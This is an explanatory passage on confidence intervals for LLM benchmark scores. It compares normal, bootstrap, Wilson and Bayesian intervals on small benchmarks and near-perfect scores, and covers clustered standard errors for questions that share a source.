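Researchers disagree about whether the usual methods' 95% intervals contain the true score 95% of the time. Miller recommends the normal formula, score ± 1.96 × SE, for evaluations with many questions, and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in simple cases. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the bell curve behind this formula when there are many independent questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that both the formula and the bootstrap give intervals that are too narrow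 when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions.

The two positions differ less than they appear to. Miller assumes many questions without saying how many, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that the formula works with thousands. They also decline to name a cutoff, because it would depend on the context. They argue that better methods are just as easy to use and no worse on large benchmarks, so nobody needs to decide whether a benchmark is large enough for the formula.

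### Measuring coverage

Nobody knows a real model's true accuracy, so researchers use simulation to measure coverage, which is how often a method's intervals contain the true value. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which made 80,000 datasets. They computed intervals for these datasets by several methods and measured each method's coverage.

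With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. A normal distribution has 92.5% of its area within 1.78 standard deviations of its mean, compared with 95% within 1.96, so the intervals were in effect about 9% too narrow. The bootstrap intervals also contained the true value less than 95% of the time, even with 10,000 resamples each, and both methods had lower coverage on smaller benchmarks.

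Coverage averages 92.5%, but it varies widely with the model's true accuracy. The binomial distribution gives the exact coverage of the normal interval for any true accuracy. With 100 questions, coverage is 94.3% for a model whose true accuracy is 50%, but 87.7% for one whose true accuracy is 95%. With 30 questions, the figures are 95.7% and 78.2%.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports a similar test on simulated answers and on random samples of real models' benchmark results. The table shows the coverage, in percent, of 95% intervals, including the Wilson interval, an alternative explained below.

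| Questions | Normal, simulated | Bootstrap, simulated | Wilson, simulated | Normal, real | Bootstrap, real | Wilson, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1 | 69.4 | 95.6 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 96.1 |
| 30 | 80.3 | 79.7 | 95.9 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 95.6 |
| 50 | 87.5 | 87.8 | 95.2 | 92.9 | 93.6 | 95.8 |
| 80 | 90.1 | 90.4 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| 100 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 94.6 | 94.9 | 95.3 | 96.2 |

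The normal formula and the bootstrap are within a point of each other in every row. Both do worse on the simulated answers because seven of the 12 accuracies Arawjo simulated were at most 10% or at least 90%. On real results, both are close to 95% by 100 questions. Arawjo still advises strongly against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 questions.

Extreme accuracies can also make bootstrap intervals unreliable on somewhat larger benchmarks. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of 10 to 250 texts. When the true accuracy was 95%, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached 95% coverage.

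### Why intervals fail near 0% and 100%

The normal formula calculates the standard error from the observed score p, and p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as p approaches 100%. A model that happens to get easy questions therefore receives a score that is too high and an interval that is too short. If it answers every question correctly, the standard error is zero and the interval is a single point. A model with a true accuracy of 95% will answer all of 30 questions correctly 21% of the time, and the interval will miss the true value each time.

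In tests of real models, Bowyer and colleagues found intervals of zero width, and others that extended past 100%, on a 20-question test of tool use and a set of 15 AIME problems. More questions make a perfect score less likely, but the normal formula still gives a zero-width interval when one occurs. *LatentMD* (2026), a study of formatting errors in model output, gives the example of 180 successes in 180 attempts, for which the normal interval runs from 100% to 100% and the Wilson interval starts at 97.9%.

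The bootstrap has the same fault because it can only redraw answers the model has already given. If all 30 answers are correct, no resample can contain a wrong one. If two are wrong, the resamples vary as they would for a model whose true accuracy was exactly 28/30. The interval's width therefore still depends on the observed score, and drawing more resamples doesn't change that.

Anglin proposes adding one artificial right answer and one artificial wrong answer to the results before resampling. For a perfect score on 30 questions, the interval then runs from about 91% to 100% instead of having zero width. In Anglin's simulations with independent texts, the adjusted bootstrap consistently had coverage of about 95% or more.

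### Wilson and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval avoids estimating the noise from the observed score. For each possible true accuracy p, it uses the standard error that a model with that accuracy would have. It keeps every p for which the observed score p̂ is no more than 1.96 of those standard errors away:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives the two ends of the interval:

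[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

If a model answers 28 of 30 questions correctly, or 93.3%, the Wilson interval runs from 78.7% to 98.2%. A model with a true accuracy of 78.7% has a standard error of 7.5 points on 30 questions, so a score of 93.3% is 1.96 standard errors above its true accuracy. At a true accuracy of 98.2%, the standard error is only about 2.5 points, which is why the interval extends much further below the score than above it.

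Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval based on the Beta-Bernoulli model. It starts with a prior in which every accuracy between 0% and 100% is equally plausible. This prior has the same weight as one extra right answer and one extra wrong answer. After S correct answers to n questions, the plausible accuracies follow a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. For 28 correct answers out of 30, the distribution is Beta(29, 3) and the interval is 78.6% to 98.0%.

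The next table compares the methods. It includes the Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true accuracy but is usually wider than necessary.

| Method | 28 of 30 correct | 30 of 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 84.4% to 102.3% | 100% to 100% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 83.3% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 78.7% to 98.2% | 88.6% to 100% |
| Beta-Bernoulli | 78.6% to 98.0% | 88.8% to 99.9% |
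| Clopper-Pearson | 77.9% to 99.2% | 88.4% to 100% |

In the simulation by Bowyer and colleagues, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals both had coverage close to 95%, even on the smallest benchmarks. The Bayesian result was bound to happen because the researchers drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. In their more informative additional tests with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of questions grew.

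The Wilson interval isn't perfect either. With 30 questions and a true accuracy of 95%, its exact coverage is 93.9%, still far better than the normal formula's 78.2%.

### Small comparisons of two strategies

Two 95% intervals that do not overlap normally imply a significant difference, but not if the intervals are too narrow. Suppose standard decoding answers 26 of 30 questions correctly and a new strategy answers all 30. The normal-approximation intervals run from 74.5% to 98.8% and from 100% to 100%, so they do not overlap. But the four-question difference is not significant under McNemar's exact test (p = 0.125). The Wilson intervals, 70.3% to 94.7% and 88.6% to 100%, do overlap.

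Intervals for the paired difference can mislead in the same way. In this example, the normal interval for the gain runs from 1.2 to 25.5 points and the paired bootstrap interval runs from 3.3 to 26.7, so both exclude zero.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated comparisons between two models. When the models' results were independent, the normal interval for the difference in accuracy contained the true difference far less often than intended on small benchmarks. Their Bayesian alternative draws an accuracy for each model from that model's Beta distribution and subtracts one from the other. It repeats this thousands of times and uses percentiles of the differences as the ends of the interval. The share of draws in which a model has the higher accuracy also estimates the probability that it is better, given the prior.

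The simulation of paired results used models that tended to succeed on the same questions. On small benchmarks, every non-Bayesian method tested fell well short of its stated coverage, while a Bayesian method that models the correlation did much better. But when the two true accuracies were equal, the paired normal interval and the Bayesian one had very similar coverage, and the Bayesian method's advantage appeared as the true difference grew. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence that normal intervals miss the size of a real gain than that they often show a gain where none exists.

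For paired results, Arawjo instead recommends an interval devised by the statisticians Bonett and Price. It adds one to each of the two discordant counts and two to the number of questions, then applies the normal formula for a paired difference. In Arawjo's tests, its coverage never fell below 90%. It had better worst-case coverage and control of false positives than the Bayesian method, which deteriorated beyond about 125 questions. No version of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage for paired right-or-wrong answers, even with 100 questions.

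In the example with 30 questions, the Bonett-Price interval runs from −1.9 to 26.9 points. It includes zero, so the gain is not significant, which is also the result of the exact test. The adjustment would matter much less on StrategyQA. USteer's gain of 11 questions with the Llama model would be significant only if there were at most 29 discordant questions, compared with 31 under the ordinary formula.

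### Questions that share a source

All the methods above treat each question as an independent draw, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. A reading test may ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Such a benchmark provides less information than one with the same number of unrelated questions.

Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends for such benchmarks, add a term for questions from the same source:

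SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here sᵢ is the result on question i, s̄ is the overall score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions that share a source. Each product is positive when the model does better than average on both questions or worse than average on both. If results within a source are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. If the questions within each source all have the same result, each source counts as a single observation.

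Miller calculated both versions of the standard error using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, about three times as large, so the score was only as precise as one from roughly 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages, the standard error grew by a factor of 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was only 1.10, so the size of the correction can't be predicted from a benchmark's structure alone.

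Guang Qiu, a statistician at Florida State University, measured how badly intervals can fail when researchers ignore that some problems come from the same source. The earlier GSM-Symbolic figures are from this study, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. Qiu drew sets of 100 problems from a small mathematics model's results, keeping the mix of difficulty levels fixed but varying the number of templates. Each row below summarises 1,000 draws.

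| Templates × variants of each | Standard deviation of score (points) | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval extended about 7 points on either side of the score in every row, regardless of how much the scores varied. Coverage exceeded 95% in the first row because those draws used a large share of the available templates, so they varied less than draws from an unlimited supply would.

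The usual bootstrap remedy is to resample whole templates, each with all its variants. This worked well with 50 templates, but with ten the intervals had only 85% coverage. The ten templates were split across three difficulty levels, with three or four at each. Resampling so few templates underestimates the variance between them by a quarter to a third on average, and the estimate is also unreliable.

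Coverage was worst on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from a single repository, resampling repositories returned the same one every time, so the interval collapsed to a point, as it does for a perfect score, and coverage was zero. Anglin found a milder version of the problem. Resampling people gave coverage below 90% when the texts came from fewer than 20 people, with about 30 texts each.

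Qiu's solution is to estimate the similarity within sources from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark. If ρ is the share of the variance that lies between sources and each source supplies m questions, the ordinary interval should be wider by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

On GSM-Symbolic, ρ was about 0.74, so the factor is about 2.8 with ten variants per template. Widening the intervals this way brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the sets with fewer than 100 templates. The method requires suitable earlier data, because ρ can differ between models.

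Some evaluations have several layers of grouping. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated tests in which AI agents make several attempts at each configuration of a scenario. Resampling only the attempts gave 17% coverage for the overall score. Resampling the configurations as well raised coverage to 56%, and also resampling the scenarios raised it to 95%.

To compare two decoding strategies, researchers can apply the clustered formula to the difference in scores on each question, since taking the difference largely cancels out shared difficulty. Clustering still matters if the new strategy helps on questions from some sources but not others, but Qiu's figures for single scores probably overstate the problem when comparing two strategies on one model.

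### Which faults matter at which size

The choice of interval formula makes almost no difference in the USteer study. If the model's true accuracy equals its observed score under standard decoding, the normal interval would contain that accuracy in 94.8% of samples of 229 StrategyQA questions and 95.1% of samples of 1,319 GSM8K questions. The Wilson interval for StrategyQA runs from 52.0% to 64.7%, within half a percentage point of the published bootstrap interval at both ends.

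The number of wrong answers matters as much as the number of questions. Qwen-3-32B scored 94.5% on GSM8K under standard decoding, with 72 wrong answers. The normal and Wilson intervals for that score agree to within 0.2 points. On 229 questions, the same accuracy would leave about 12 wrong answers, and the normal interval's coverage would fall to 92.8%.

With 30 questions and a true accuracy of 50% or 60%, the normal interval contains the true accuracy about 94% to 96% of the time. Its main drawback is its width, nearly 18 points on either side of the estimate. When accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, both the normal interval and the percentile bootstrap are unreliable, so researchers should use Wilson or Bayesian intervals for the individual scores and an exact test to compare the strategies.

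Questions that share a source can be a problem in a benchmark of any size. MGSM has nearly twice as many questions as GSM8K, which has 1,319, but Miller's clustered standard error for MGSM was 1.6 points. At the same accuracy, 1,319 independent questions would give a standard error of about 1.2 points.
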